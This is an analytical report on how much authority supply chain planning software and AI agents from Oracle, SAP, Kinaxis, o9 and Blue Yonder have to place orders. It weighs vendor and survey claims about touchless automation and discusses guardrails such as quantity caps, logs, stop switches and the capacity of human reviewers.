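1. The planner opens the application and chooses a replenishment plan. By default it lists the three cases of an item running out at a location that put the most revenue at risk.
2. The planner selects one for review. The application analyses the cause and suggests remedies in a fixed order: speed up existing orders, create new ones, then raise the values in the stock policy.
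3. The planner accepts all the suggestions or chooses some of them, after looking at a graph of their effect on future stock.
4. The planner reruns the plan as a simulation.
5. The planner opens a table of planned orders and releases the ones needed.

The planner makes two decisions here, to accept the remedy and to release the order. This is acting after approval, though the software does less by itself than that phrase might suggest.

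Oracle has good reason to require both decisions. It warns that the suggestions can be wrong because a language model helps produce them, and that they don't account for lead times or supply limits further up the chain. For the delayed sauce, the application would first suggest speeding up the order the supplier postponed. If that didn't fill the gap, it would suggest a new order due before the supplier can get jars. A planner who had read the email would reject both. The third remedy, a higher stock policy, can cause trouble for longer because it keeps increasing orders after the jar shortage ends.

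In its April marketing, Oracle said its applications would bring decisions to people where human judgement changes the outcome. By June it had changed this to "where desired", with the need for judgement given as an example. The new wording implies that the customer decides when the software must consult a person. Oracle's brief on autonomous supply chains similarly describes agents that customers "can set" to work autonomously. The instructions for the Command Center, however, contain no step for switching approval off.

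Another Oracle product, the Planning Order Release Assistant, gives the software more authority. According to Oracle's instructions for it, *AI Agent*, a planner selects a group of planned orders and submits them. The agent compares each order with thresholds in a document that the planner's company has uploaded and marks it for release if it passes. In Oracle's example, the agent holds back orders that would supply a customer more than seven days late, and the planner doesn't need to look at the rest.

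The first version handled 200 orders at a time. Oracle's *AI Agent* page on batch processing describes an increase to 4,000 in one transaction and calls the process "auto-release". A planner who submits 4,000 orders approves the use of the thresholds without approving each order. An order marked for release isn't yet a purchase order, but the mark is meant to let it proceed without individual review. Of the products covered here that have public instructions, this one comes closest to autonomous action, though a person still has to start every run.

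How safe this is depends on the thresholds. A company can set them by uploading a document, which must follow Oracle's numbering, indentation and introductory wording because a language model has to interpret it. Otherwise, the agent uses default values. The rules can cover 23 types of exception, most of them about late orders, shortages or substitutions. None applies to an order simply because it is unusually large. A mistaken order for 2,930 cases of sauce instead of 293 would arrive on time and leave no shop short, so it could pass every rule. A company can limit an order's value, but only as a condition within one of the 23 types.

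According to Oracle's *AI Agent* page on root cause analysis, users at first couldn't see which condition had made the agent hold back an order. A later update shows the exception, the threshold and the order's value. In Oracle's example, two orders worth $1,500 exceeded the $100 limit for orders at risk from a resource shortage.

Oracle takes a similar approach with its order management agents. When the order system fails to process a warehouse's response, a user has to click a button to show the exceptions before the Order Exception Assistant starts, according to Oracle's *AI Agent* page on that product.

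The clearest account of a recent SAP release is *SAP IBP 2608*, written by Hendriks for a consultancy that installs SAP's software. It describes the August 2026 update to Integrated Business Planning. A planner facing a shortage can ask SAP's assistant, Joule, which stock transfers would prevent it. Joule then builds and runs the scenario and presents options, such as a transfer or another vendor, for the planner to choose from. This is a large advance on the earlier assistant, which found screens and answered questions from the help pages.

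The same update added Lead Time Intelligence, which looks for changes in how long suppliers take to deliver and proposes corrections to the master data. If the sauce supplier had been taking nine days for several months, the feature could propose replacing the 7 in the database and show the effects of the change. A planner then approves or rejects the proposal. The feature works from trends in the records, so it would probably miss a delay that the supplier mentioned only in an email.

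### Features on sale and features promised

Vendors often announce a product long before customers can use it, as o9 did with APEX. o9 (2026) says it introduced APEX in 2025, but it used the word "launches" in the headline of a March 2026 announcement. APEX was still not generally available in July 2026, when Nucleus Research's *Highlights from aim10x Europe 2026 and the business value of APEX* (2026) gave September as the scheduled date. It is unclear whether o9 met that date.

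APEX would extend what o9's software is allowed to do. The agents that o9 released in June 2025 analyse data to explain what happened and why, predict what is likely to happen, and recommend what the company should do about it. APEX would add a cycle in which the software compares results with the plan, learns from the differences and improves the company's policies. The last function o9 lists for APEX is to "progressively automate well-governed decisions and workflows". A new customer would presumably begin with recommendations and hand over decisions later, so even an on-time release in September would not have meant autonomous ordering that month.

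In February 2026, Kinaxis also planned to add orchestrator agents later that year, as well as secure connections to other companies' agents. The orchestrators would coordinate several agents and decide the order in which they work. This matters for oversight because a planner would review the result of a whole sequence instead of one agent's suggestion. The orchestrators' current status is unclear too. Kinaxis has a fairly good record with Agent Studio, the product they build on, which was in limited availability in October 2025 and open to customers four months later.

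In its guide to the May announcements, SAP planned to release the Manufacturing Assistant in the second quarter of 2026 and the assistants for logistics and equipment maintenance in the third. The Planning Assistant and the assistants for product design and dealings with suppliers would come last, in the fourth quarter. The Planning Assistant would handle exceptions, unmet demand and the causes of excess stock, and would have the most influence over replenishment. Some AI features for planners reached customers earlier, according to the August update.

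SAP also planned to release some of its tools for supervising agents after the first of the assistants. In May, customers could already keep a register of their agents and require a formal review before one went live. The tools for checking whether an agent had called the right programs, and for managing its access rights centrally, were due in the third quarter. Until then, a company that adopted the Manufacturing Assistant on its planned release date would have had to supervise it without them.

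The table compares the main products, using the four degrees of authority where they fit.

| Product | What it can do | Authority | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder's five agents | Diagnose shortages, recommend remedies and routes, assign carriers, move warehouse workers | Approval needed in the 2025 announcement, but not on the product page | On sale |
| Kinaxis Maestro Agents | Flag problems and recommend actions | Recommend | Available since October 2025 |
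| Kinaxis Agent Studio | Lets customers build agents that recommend actions or start automated workflows | Depends on the workflow | Available since February 2026 |
| Kinaxis orchestrator agents | Coordinate several agents | Human oversight promised, details open | Planned for 2026 |
| o9's agents | Explain results, identify risks, suggest changes to the plan | Recommend | Available since June 2025 |
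| o9 APEX | Learns from results and automates some decisions | Increases in stages | Scheduled for September 2026 |
| Oracle Inventory Planning Command Center | Suggests faster deliveries, new orders and higher stock policies | Act after approval | Available since June 2026 |
| Oracle Planning Order Release Assistant | Marks orders for release if they pass thresholds | Planner starts each run but need not review orders that pass | Available since early 2026 |
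| SAP Lead Time Intelligence | Proposes corrections to lead times | Act after approval | Released in August 2026 |
| SAP Planning Assistant | Handles exceptions, unmet demand and causes of excess stock | "Guided action" within guardrails | Planned for late 2026 |

Few of the documents explicitly state a default. Readers can infer Oracle's from the steps a user has to take, but Blue Yonder's documents differ on what the default is. A buyer would need to check the settings on a newly installed system to be sure.

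Oracle has published a comparison of itself with six competitors on "write-back", which it defines as an agent's ability to execute transactions autonomously in other systems after analysing their data. It gives itself full marks, SAP a partial rating, and Blue Yonder, Kinaxis and RELEX a lower one. Oracle gives little evidence for these ratings. For Blue Yonder, it cites only the limited availability of agents across the product range, which does not show whether an agent can change a record. It is still useful to ask any vendor whether its agents meet Oracle's definition. This includes Oracle, whose Command Center leaves the release of orders to the planner.

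RELEX sells forecasting and replenishment software, mainly to retailers. Oracle gives it a full rating for demand and supply planning but only a partial one for agents. Manhattan Associates entered the same market from warehouse and transport execution systems, and project44 and FourKites entered it from freight tracking. All of them now also market AI agents. Agents in execution and freight software work closer to the physical goods, so there is less time to correct a mistake.

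### Gartner's warning about "agent washing"

At its supply chain conference in Barcelona in May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned of "agent washing", the practice of relabelling conventional automation as agentic. Jan Snoeckx, the analyst who presented the warning, said that most current features improve the user's experience by interpreting questions, recommending actions and holding conversations, but rarely change how a company makes decisions or how good those decisions are. Gartner is concerned that companies will invest in the wrong product and then find it hard to switch.

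Gartner also said that true autonomous planning would require software to generate plans, select the best one and carry it out, all without human intervention. Most products don't yet do all of this, and Gartner thinks any vendor that claims end-to-end autonomous planning before 2027 is overstating what is possible.

Oracle's Command Center falls short of this standard because the planner chooses among the remedies and releases the orders. The new features in SAP's August update also fall short, since they prepare options and proposals for a planner. Blue Yonder's product page comes closest to the kind of claim Gartner had in mind, with its "fully Autonomous" agents that act on systems of record. But resolving one disruption is a much smaller task than producing and carrying out a complete plan, so Blue Yonder could defend its wording without claiming to pass Gartner's test.

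However, the test measures autonomy, while agent washing concerns whether a product is agentic. An agent that waits for a planner's consent would fail the test, whereas Microsoft's scheduled job for releasing orders needs neither a person nor AI. Gartner also advises buyers to ask whether a product can independently reorder its objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt how it carries out a decision, which is a more useful criterion for detecting agent washing.

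Oracle's Planning Order Release Assistant does none of these things in its published instructions. It compares orders with fixed thresholds, much as Microsoft's filter selects orders by fixed criteria. The language model is used most visibly to interpret a rules document that the company must format exactly. The product may save planners a lot of time, but "agent" is a generous name for it. The sauce example in SAP's August update fits the word better, because Joule has to turn an open question about a shortage into a scenario and a set of alternatives, even though it has less authority over the final order.

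The vendors have since replied to Gartner's warning at most indirectly. Oracle repeated its claim about moving "beyond assistance to execution" in June, five weeks after the warning, without mentioning it. In an article for SAP published the same month as the warning, Metzger concedes that supply chains "don't become autonomous overnight" and expects progress one workflow at a time. That is close to Gartner's advice, though SAP still chose "Autonomous" for the product's name. Vendors have reason to be careful about contradicting Gartner in public, since they advertise its rankings. o9 lists its Gartner awards in the announcement of APEX, and Oracle uses Gartner's scores against SAP in its comparison table. Gartner also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice to the buyers it warned.

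Gartner recommends that companies start using agents for well-defined, high-volume tasks where mistakes do little harm, and wait until at least 2027 to use them for negotiating with other companies or changing cost trade-offs. Its examples of good early tasks include touchless forecasting for products with stable demand and automated changes to replenishment parameters, the inputs to formulas such as the order-up-to rule. The second example is harder to accept, because a mistaken lead time affects every order until someone notices it, not just one. SAP's Lead Time Intelligence proposes this kind of change, but SAP has a planner approve it first.

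## How far companies let these systems run without review

Most companies that use AI in supply chain planning still have a person make or approve the important decisions. It is less clear how many routine decisions go unreviewed. The main surveys of 2025 and 2026 covered strategy, staffing, investment and trust, but their published results don't include a count of orders sent without review. A few companies report high rates of automation, up to 90% in one case, but their figures measure different things, and AI agents account for little of the highest rates.

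### What the surveys asked

Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Supply Chain Planning 2026* that "fully autonomous planning remains an aspiration". They base this on interviews, work with clients, and a survey of more than 180 planning leaders that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran in the last quarter of 2025. When asked which uses of technology had delivered the most value, with multiple answers allowed, 74% of respondents chose dashboards and reporting, about 20% chose planning automation, and 7% chose agentic or generative AI.

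A company's answer about where it finds value is weak evidence of how much authority it gives its software. A company whose software reorders sauce every night might not consider that a source of new value, while one that chose "agentic AI" might only have a chat assistant. BCG also sells advice on reorganising planning departments, so it has an interest in finding that AI alone isn't enough. Still, its low figure for agents is consistent with other estimates.

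Gartner (2026) surveyed 509 supply chain leaders between July and October 2025. According to Chain Store Age, 51% named changes in ways of working driven by AI as an important influence on their plans up to 2027. Gartner also found that 55% expected agentic AI to reduce the need for entry-level hiring. Managers can hold these expectations even if their companies don't use any agents. Gartner reports that high-performing companies had adopted agentic AI significantly more than others, but its announcement gives no percentages. The difference may also arise because successful companies have more money to spend on new software.

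A smaller survey in October and November 2025 asked 140 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $250 million about their AI strategies. Gartner (2026) reported in May that only 17% were redesigning their processes immediately, while 83% were adding AI to particular tasks or expanding its use gradually. Caleb Thomson, the analyst who presented the results, said that few organisations had truly embedded AI in their core operations, even among those already seeing a return on it.

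RELEX's January 2026 survey of 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing and wholesale came closest to asking how much authority they would give AI. It found that 54% preferred AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decision. Another 10% would give AI more authority, but published descriptions of their position differ. The Shelby Report (2026), a grocery trade publication, describes them as willing to trust AI to make "fully independent" decisions. RELEX Solutions' *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) describes them once as trusting AI with critical decisions without human review, and elsewhere as comfortable with letting it make some decisions alone. A manager who lets software reorder sauce but not choose suppliers would fit only the last description.

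RELEX also suspects that some of the 15% who don't plan to use AI already have it in their forecasting software without knowing it. Surveys could therefore miss a lot of automatic ordering, especially the older kind that doesn't need a language model.

Estimates suggest that very few companies use agents. Gartner (2026) estimates that 5% of enterprises had agentic features in their supply chain software in 2025. OMP's *Agentic AI, autonomous planning, decision-centric planning*, a page from another planning vendor, cites a July 2026 Gartner report that puts agentic AI for planning at less than 1% of its target market. Both figures can be right because supply chain software covers much more than planning. Neither shows how many of these agents may act without approval.

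The July figure comes from Gartner's Hype Cycle, a yearly chart that places technologies in five phases of maturity. In the previous edition, agentic AI was in the first phase, the "Innovation Trigger", while autonomous planning had passed the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" (Gartner, 2025). Expectations fall after this peak, which can happen before many companies use the technology. Gartner attributes the slow adoption of autonomous planning partly to customers' distrust of the output and the lack of transparency about the algorithms.

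Most of this fieldwork ended before vendors released their 2026 products, so actual use is probably higher now, but the general picture doesn't seem to have changed. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, September 2026) states that most supply chains still need people to interpret the software's output and act on it across disconnected systems. Metzger works for SAP, which would gain from describing the market as further along.

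### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

Gartner's forecasts are much more dramatic than its measurements. The boldest is that 60% of supply chain disruptions "will be resolved without human intervention" by 2031 (Gartner, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the current share or define a disruption, so it will be hard to tell whether the prediction has come true.

The definition matters a lot. Suppose the supermarket chain has 100 disruptions in a month, and 60 of them are trucks running a few hours late. Software that rescheduled those 60 unloading appointments would meet the forecast, even if people handled the glass shortage, the port strike and every other costly disruption. In the same announcement, Gartner also advises companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now.

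Gartner expects the share of enterprises with agentic features to rise from 5% to 60% by 2030, and spending on software with such features to grow from less than $2 billion to $53 billion. The spending figure includes software with AI assistants, which may only answer questions. Gartner (2025) had earlier forecast that half of all cross-functional supply chain products would use agents to carry out decisions autonomously by 2030. Customers can still leave the approval step switched on in such products, and Gartner expects companies' use of these features to lag behind what vendors offer.

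### AB InBev's touchless plans

The strongest customer claim is about the brewer AB InBev, which began working with o9 in 2019. According to o9 Solutions' *o9 CEO Charts the Next Agentic AI Frontier in Enterprise Planning* (2025), teams in the brewer's advanced markets run 90% of planning processes without manual intervention. The article doesn't include the measurement method or the earlier rate.

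Michael Kress, AB InBev's global vice president of supply chain planning, told a conference in San Diego that touchless operation had passed 90% in key markets, according to *세계 최대 맥주회사 AB InBev의 디지털 공급망 혁신*, a Korean-language article from o9 Solutions. The figure seems to be AB InBev's own measurement, published by its vendor.

Other figures for the same company are lower. o9 Solutions' *Featured Value Creation Case Study* reports that 85% of demand plans in the United States are touchless. A more recent account, o9 Solutions' *How AB InBev Is Building a Touchless Planning Organization*, gives 80–90% for forecasts in some markets, but only "above 70% or 80%" in several markets for supply network planning, which turns a forecast into production and stock movements. In April, o9 Solutions (2026) posted a talk by Kress, *AB InBev's Touchless Planning Journey*, whose description puts touchless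 planning at "nearly 70%" without naming a market.

AB InBev now uses the software in more than 20 countries, up from eight at the time of the San Diego conference, and the 70% figure may include countries that adopted it recently. The rate therefore hasn't necessarily fallen from 90%, but the 90% figure on its own probably describes the company's best markets.

These rates are also weak evidence about AI agents, because they come from forecasting models and an optimiser whose results planners have learned to accept. In the more recent account, AB InBev is still piloting o9's newer AI features, which answer planners' questions and explain the optimiser's decisions. This is a sensible division of work, and Gartner also considers traditional automation well suited to repetitive, simple tasks. But it means the best-documented example of planning without intervention mostly involves the older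 technology.

People also remained involved in the planning. The case study defines touchless plans as ones that require "minimal human intervention", so plans with small manual changes could still qualify. At the time of the conference, 700 planners were spending 10,000 hours a month on the platform, or about 14 hours each. They presumably spent some of that time reading and approving plans that nobody changed.

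AB InBev uses a "forecast value-add toolkit" to help decide which parts of its forecast planners should leave alone. The toolkit checks whether planners' changes over several months made the forecast better or worse. Where the changes repeatedly made no difference or did harm, the company considers making that part of the forecast "touchless", meaning planners would no longer adjust it.

This test works well for forecasts because the software's original number is still on record. If the software predicted sales of 800 cases of sauce, the planner raised that to 900 and the shops sold 810, the change made the forecast worse. The test is harder to apply to orders because once the chain has bought 900 cases, nobody can directly observe what would have happened with 800. AB InBev hasn't published overall results from the toolkit, so it is unclear how often its planners improved on the software.

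### What a touchless rate counts

A touchless rate is the share of work that software handles without a planner's changes. It can be measured in forecasts, plans, order lines or money, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a company sends out 1,000 order lines in a week, each covering one product on a purchase order. The software handles 950 of them alone, worth $200 each, and planners change the other 50, worth $20,000 each. The touchless rate is 95% by order lines but about 16% by money.

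| What the chain counts | Untouched | Total | Touchless rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lines | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Money | $190,000 | $1,190,000 | 16% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common, because companies deliberately send their largest orders to people. A guardrail that holds every order above 500 cases would produce this kind of gap. A high rate by line can therefore mean the guardrails work well, though it doesn't mean software controls most of the spending.

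The touchless rate also depends on the unit counted. A yearly forecast for sauce contains 52 weekly numbers. If a planner changes one of them before a promotion, the rate is 98% if the company counts weekly numbers and zero if it counts whole plans. AB InBev's 85% is a share of demand plans, but o9 doesn't say how much a planner can change before a plan stops being touchless.

People can also influence a touchless order by changing its inputs. Kress describes how AB InBev raised its touchless rates by improving the data and building planners' knowledge into the system. If a planner changes the lead time for sauce from 7 days to 17, the resulting order of 1,340 cases counts as touchless, even though the planner's change produced most of it. Some of the planners' work has moved to an earlier stage. They may also do work that the platform can't record. Garro and colleagues found that many planners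 go back to spreadsheets even after their company buys planning software.

A low touchless rate isn't always a problem. Garro and colleagues describe a medical technology company whose planning software used lead times and capacity limits that didn't match its operations. The software kept proposing too much production, so planners had to override it. Once the company corrected the inputs and improved its planning process, the demand figure driving its plans fell by about $100 million. If its managers had insisted on touchless plans before making those corrections, the company would have made a lot of goods that nobody needed.

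A company that makes its touchless rate a target, as AB InBev has, risks giving planners who are judged on that rate a reason to leave doubtful numbers unchanged. AB InBev checks whether past changes helped, which offers some protection because it can show that a planner was right to intervene.

The 25 billion daily "predictions" in Blue Yonder's article become "25 Billion Decisions a Day" in the headline of Breaking the Bottleneck's *Friday 5*, a newsletter interview with Burchett. In the interview itself, Burchett speaks of predictions throughout. A chain with 1,000 shops that forecasts 20,000 products for each of the next 14 days makes 280 million predictions a night, most of which lead to no order. About 90 such chains would account for the 25 billion. Burchett also says in the interview that completely autonomous supply chains are still some way off.

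### Freight tasks and saved hours

C.H. Robinson, an American logistics company that arranges freight for other businesses, provides better evidence of software acting alone, but its most quoted figure has changed as others have repeated it. Deloitte's *The Agentic Supply Chain* states that the company's agents processed over three million freight tasks in 2025, "producing a documented 30 percent productivity increase".

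C.H. Robinson (2025), the company's own announcement of 16 April 2025, gives three million as the running total. The company had announced its first generative AI agents during 2024, so the total can't be a count for 2025 alone. The productivity gain covers 2023 and 2024, so most of it came before the tasks that Deloitte credits with producing it. In the announcement, the company says only that generative AI played "a key role" in the gain, and doesn't explain how it measured productivity or how much of the improvement came from other changes.

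Nearly all of the tasks are price quotes, orders and appointments, with about a million of each. If every shipment needed one of each, these three million tasks would cover a million shipments, less than 3% of the 37 million that C.H. Robinson handles a year. The real share is impossible to calculate, because a customer may ask for several quotes and never ship anything.

C.H. Robinson looks much more automated when only one type of order is counted. The company has also reported that it automates more than 75% of its less-than-truckload orders, shipments that share a truck with other customers' goods. That figure probably includes older forms of automation, such as direct links between computers. The agent featured in that announcement, which looks up the freight class of goods, was handling about 2,000 orders a day.

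The company says it now accepts loads in under 90 seconds for more than 5,200 customers who order by email, when they might once have waited up to four hours for an employee to reach the message. Ninety seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to check each order, so the system very likely accepts them autonomously. Accepting a load is also fairly simple because the customer has already decided what to ship, whereas deciding how much sauce to buy requires a forecast, and a mistake may take weeks to show.

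More recent figures are vaguer. A later company article about C.H. Robinson's agents, which by then numbered more than 30, still gave three million tasks "to date". By May 2026, presentation slides from C.H. Robinson (2026) cited "hundreds" of agents and "millions" of tasks, but they don't show whether the amount of work the agents did without review had grown with their number.

Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* describes a move towards "fully autonomous agents" in the company's own supply chain, but its examples are more modest than that phrase suggests. It reports more than 25 agents and applications already in use and a goal of over 100 by the end of 2026. Of its three examples, one simulates demand for data centre equipment and another recommends shipping routes. The third forecasts how much storage space spare parts will need and "proactively mitigates" shortages, which might mean it takes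 some action itself.

Microsoft estimates that AI in logistics saves its teams "hundreds of hours each month". Even 900 hours a month would equal the work of only about six full-time employees, in a company with more than 400 data centres. Microsoft doesn't say how long the same work took before it used AI.

### Effects on cost, stock and service

AB InBev reports the most detailed results. According to the case study, the company's planning programme cut stock by 20%, raised forecast accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, to 87%, and achieved a service level of 99.5% in the United States. The more recent account puts the stock reduction at nearly 25%. Better planning probably explains at least some of these large improvements.

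The figures are also before-and-after comparisons with no comparison group. The rollout began in 2020, so it coincided with the pandemic and the recovery from it, and AB InBev retrained its planners and changed its processes at the same time. Garro and colleagues describe a similar case at a medical products company, where forecast accuracy rose from about 65% to above 75% after the company introduced AI forecasting, centralised its forecasting team and standardised its methods. Neither case shows how much the software contributed or isolates the effect of letting it act without review.

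Deloitte cites Walmart, which uses agents for stock, supplier negotiations and logistics. Walmart's revenue grew by 5% while its inventory grew by only 2.6%. Deloitte calls these results "consistent with" precise AI-driven inventory management and describes them as outcomes a finance chief can audit. An auditor can confirm the revenue and inventory figures, but not that agents caused the difference between them. Prices, product mix and store openings could have the same effect.

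None of these companies has published a controlled comparison of reviewed and unreviewed orders. The existing controlled tests of language models mostly use simulated businesses. Cachon and Fisher's 1997 study of Campbell Soup is still more informative here than most recent claims, because it separated the benefit of better ordering rules from the benefit of having someone else place the order.

A large chain could run a similar test on agents by letting the software order a random half of its products without review, keeping human approval for the rest, and comparing stock, lost sales and freight costs after a year. Splitting by warehouse instead of by product would be more likely to skew the comparison, because transfers between warehouses would spread the effects of one group's orders to the other.

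Companies could supply some of the missing information from their own logs, without an experiment. The logs should show how many changes agents made without approval, how much money those orders involved, and how often someone later had to cancel or reverse them. Neither the vendors nor the customers behind these claims have released those three numbers together.

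## Limits on an agent's actions and what human reviewers can catch

A supermarket chain that lets an agent order sauce without approval can still limit the damage from a mistake. It can block some orders, send others to a planner, test the agent before it goes live, keep a log, reverse bad orders or switch the agent off. Each control misses some errors, and those that rely on planners also depend on how much time a planner has for each case.

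### Caps, margin rules and service rules

A cap on quantity is the simplest guardrail. With a limit of 500 cases, the software would hold a mistaken order for 2,930 cases of sauce until a planner had looked at it. But it would not hold the same amount split into six orders of fewer than 500 cases each. A cap can also fail when the unit is wrong. If the software compares only the numbers, an order for 293 pallets instead of 293 cases would pass.

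A cap on value would catch the pallets if the software used the price of a pallet. A daily spending limit for each product would catch the six smaller orders, though a budget may also change how a language model orders. Neither limit would catch a small error spread over many orders. Suppose the chain sends 200,000 order lines a day, each worth about $200, and a faulty forecast makes all of them 5% too large. The chain then buys roughly $2 million of unneeded goods a day, but no single line looks unusual.

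Rules on price and margin guard against bad terms. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes two failures of automatic pricing. In one, a textbook was priced at $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, and small vendors lost up to £100,000. A maximum price would have prevented the first failure, and a minimum margin would have prevented the second. In purchasing, a margin rule would stop an agent from paying a second supplier more for sauce than the shops charge for it. But it would not stop an order for 2,930 cases at the usual price, because the margin on each case would be normal.

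Caps and margin rules also don't stop an agent from ordering too little. If the agent overlooks the email about glass jars, it orders the usual 293 cases when the longer lead time calls for 1,340. A service rule, such as a minimum availability of 95%, covers this kind of failure, but if it measures actual availability, it is triggered only when the shelves are already empty. A rule based on forecast availability can be triggered earlier, but only if the forecast uses the correct lead time, which the agent failed to enter.

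*Autonomy Doesn't Fail Because AI Isn't Smart Enough*, an essay by Blue Yonder's design team, recommends stating risk limits in terms that software can apply. Its example is a maximum percentage change in working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day operations, each time the software reallocates stock. Such a limit is much more useful than telling an agent to be careful, but small changes can still add up. With a limit of 1% per reallocation, working capital could grow by 35% over 30 reallocations.

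### Trials, logs, reversal and the stop switch

Before a company lets an agent change its records, it can run the agent without write access and compare the agent's proposals with the planners' decisions. Gieger and Metzger describe a similar approach, in which people validate an agent's proposals at first and its autonomy increases as the company builds a record of decisions.

A company learns a lot about ordinary orders from a trial but little about rare events. If the agent handles 30 disruptions without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent gets fewer than about one in ten wrong. A trial in spring also won't include Christmas. Because the agent sends nothing during the trial, the company can't find out how suppliers respond, or what happens when a transfer order goes through but the truck booking fails.

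A log helps a company find the cause of an error and may later help settle who is legally responsible, but it doesn't prevent the error. o9 Solutions has demonstrated a "Decision Replay System" that records planning decisions, compares them with what happened and looks for causes. In the demonstration, a finance chief asks why excess stock has jumped by $300 million, and the software lists causes such as planners' overrides, bulk purchases based on outdated prices and factories that made too much. Finding these causes by hand could take weeks, but the company already owns the excess stock when the finance chief asks. A log of actions also doesn't show actions an agent should have taken but didn't, such as the sauce transfer.

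Cancelling a mistaken order can delay stock even when the supplier agrees. Suppose a planner notices the order for 2,930 cases after three days and cancels all of it. The order-up-to rule bought nothing during those days because so much sauce was already on order. It now places a new order, which arrives three days later than the correct one would have. Reducing the original order to 293 cases would avoid the delay.

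A stop switch limits how long an error continues, but someone has to notice the error first. If the chain sends its 200,000 lines evenly over 24 hours, 25,000 will go out in the three hours it might take to find the fault and agree to stop. If it sends them in one overnight batch, all of them will have gone out before the planners arrive.

Stopping the software also causes problems, because the shops keep selling and need restocking. Blue Yonder's *From Capability to Dependence* describes the moment when demand swings, supply tightens and someone has to decide whether to leave the software on. It recommends interventions that adjust the software's policy without disrupting coordination. For example, the chain could revoke the language model's permission to place orders but keep the order-up-to rule running. It would have to build and test that arrangement in advance.

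### Central control: SAP's AI Agent Hub

A company can only control the agents it knows about. Inclusion Cloud's *SAP AI Agent Hub Features, Integrations, and Licensing* cites research by SAP and Oxford Economics in which only 44% of businesses kept a registry of their agents and 32% had controls on the agents' cost or usage. In a large retailer, the purchasing, transport and warehouse departments could each have an agent that changes stock records without the others knowing.

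SAP's AI Agent Hub is meant to bring such agents under one set of controls. According to SAP, it automatically finds agents built on software from SAP, Microsoft, Google, AWS, Databricks and ServiceNow, and lists them in a registry. Each agent can then go through a formal assessment that records its risk rating and the regulations that apply to it.

The hub also monitors agents as they work. A manager can open a session and see every call the agent made to another program, along with the response time. "Agent mining" compares the steps an agent took with the path its builders intended. If the sauce agent was supposed to check stock in the next region before buying more, this comparison could show that it had started skipping the check.

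The nearest thing to a stop switch is the hub's control over the servers that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol. SAP says that agents in live operations can call only verified servers, and that they lose access to a server when its verification status changes. If the chain's agents create purchase orders through one such server, withdrawing its verification would presumably stop all of them from ordering through it. This is fast, but it also stops agents that were working properly.

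An earlier version of the hub, in SAP's LeanIX product, was mainly an inventory of agents intended for the people who manage a company's applications. The full hub is due in the third quarter of 2026. In *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), the analyst firm Forrester accepts that the full hub can find and list other vendors' agents, but says SAP has not yet proven that it can enforce its controls on those agents as strictly as on its own.

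Even perfect enforcement would not limit order quantities, because the functions SAP lists cover only an agent's identity, access and behaviour. An agent could have a valid registration, call the correct programs in the intended sequence and still buy 2,930 cases of sauce, so the chain would also need the cap on order size.

### How many cases a team can review

An approval threshold sends certain orders to a person, who can notice things that no fixed rule covers, but this review takes time. If planners spent three minutes on each of the chain's 200,000 daily order lines, the chain would need 1,250 of them working eight hours a day. If the software flagged only 2% of the lines, 25 planners could review the 4,000 cases at the same pace. With only ten planners, each case would get 72 seconds.

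In 72 seconds a planner can compare an order with last week's, but probably can't find the supplier's email, read it and check the stock in another region. Such workloads existed long before AI agents. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer whose four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8% of them. Working 40 hours each on nothing else, they would have had about 22 seconds per forecast.

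The chain can reduce the work by flagging fewer orders, but then more errors go out unreviewed. The table assumes that 1,000 of the 200,000 lines are wrong and that the software flags the most suspicious lines first. The error counts are invented.

| Share flagged | Cases a day | Planners needed at three minutes a case | Wrong orders among the flagged cases | Wrong orders nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
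| 2% | 4,000 | 25 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.8% | 1,600 | 10 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.4% | 800 | 5 | 250 | 750 |

Lowering the rate from 2% to 0.8% saves the work of 15 planners, but it also means that another 200 wrong orders a day go unreviewed. Fewer cases are also flagged, which could easily make it look as if the agent has improved.

For a chain with only ten planners, the lower rate may still be better. Suppose that at a rate of 0.8%, planners have three minutes for each case and recognise 80% of the wrong orders they see. They would catch 320 wrong orders. To catch as many at 2%, with only 72 seconds for each case, they would have to recognise 53% of those they see. The chain could test whether they can by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the planners catch.

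The order of the queue can also affect what reviewers catch. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast review meetings change more of the early forecasts and, as they tire, approve the later ones with little scrutiny. Fildes and Goodwin advise reviewing the most important products first. A queue sorted oldest first, or alphabetically by product, could leave the most expensive order until the end of the day.

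### When planners' changes help

The calculation assumes that a planner who changes an order improves it, but research on overrides shows that this is often wrong. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four supply chain companies. Software produced each forecast, which planners could then change. On average, their changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

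According to the 2007 article on the same research, the companies changed an average of 75% of their forecasts. At the companies other than the retailer, this reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning that demand turned out lower than the software's original forecast. If these companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

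The retailer's results looked far worse, since upward changes raised its error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage rather than likely demand. In an automated system, the order-up-to rule would then add safety stock to a forecast that already included a safety margin, and the company would pay for more stock than it needed.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues.

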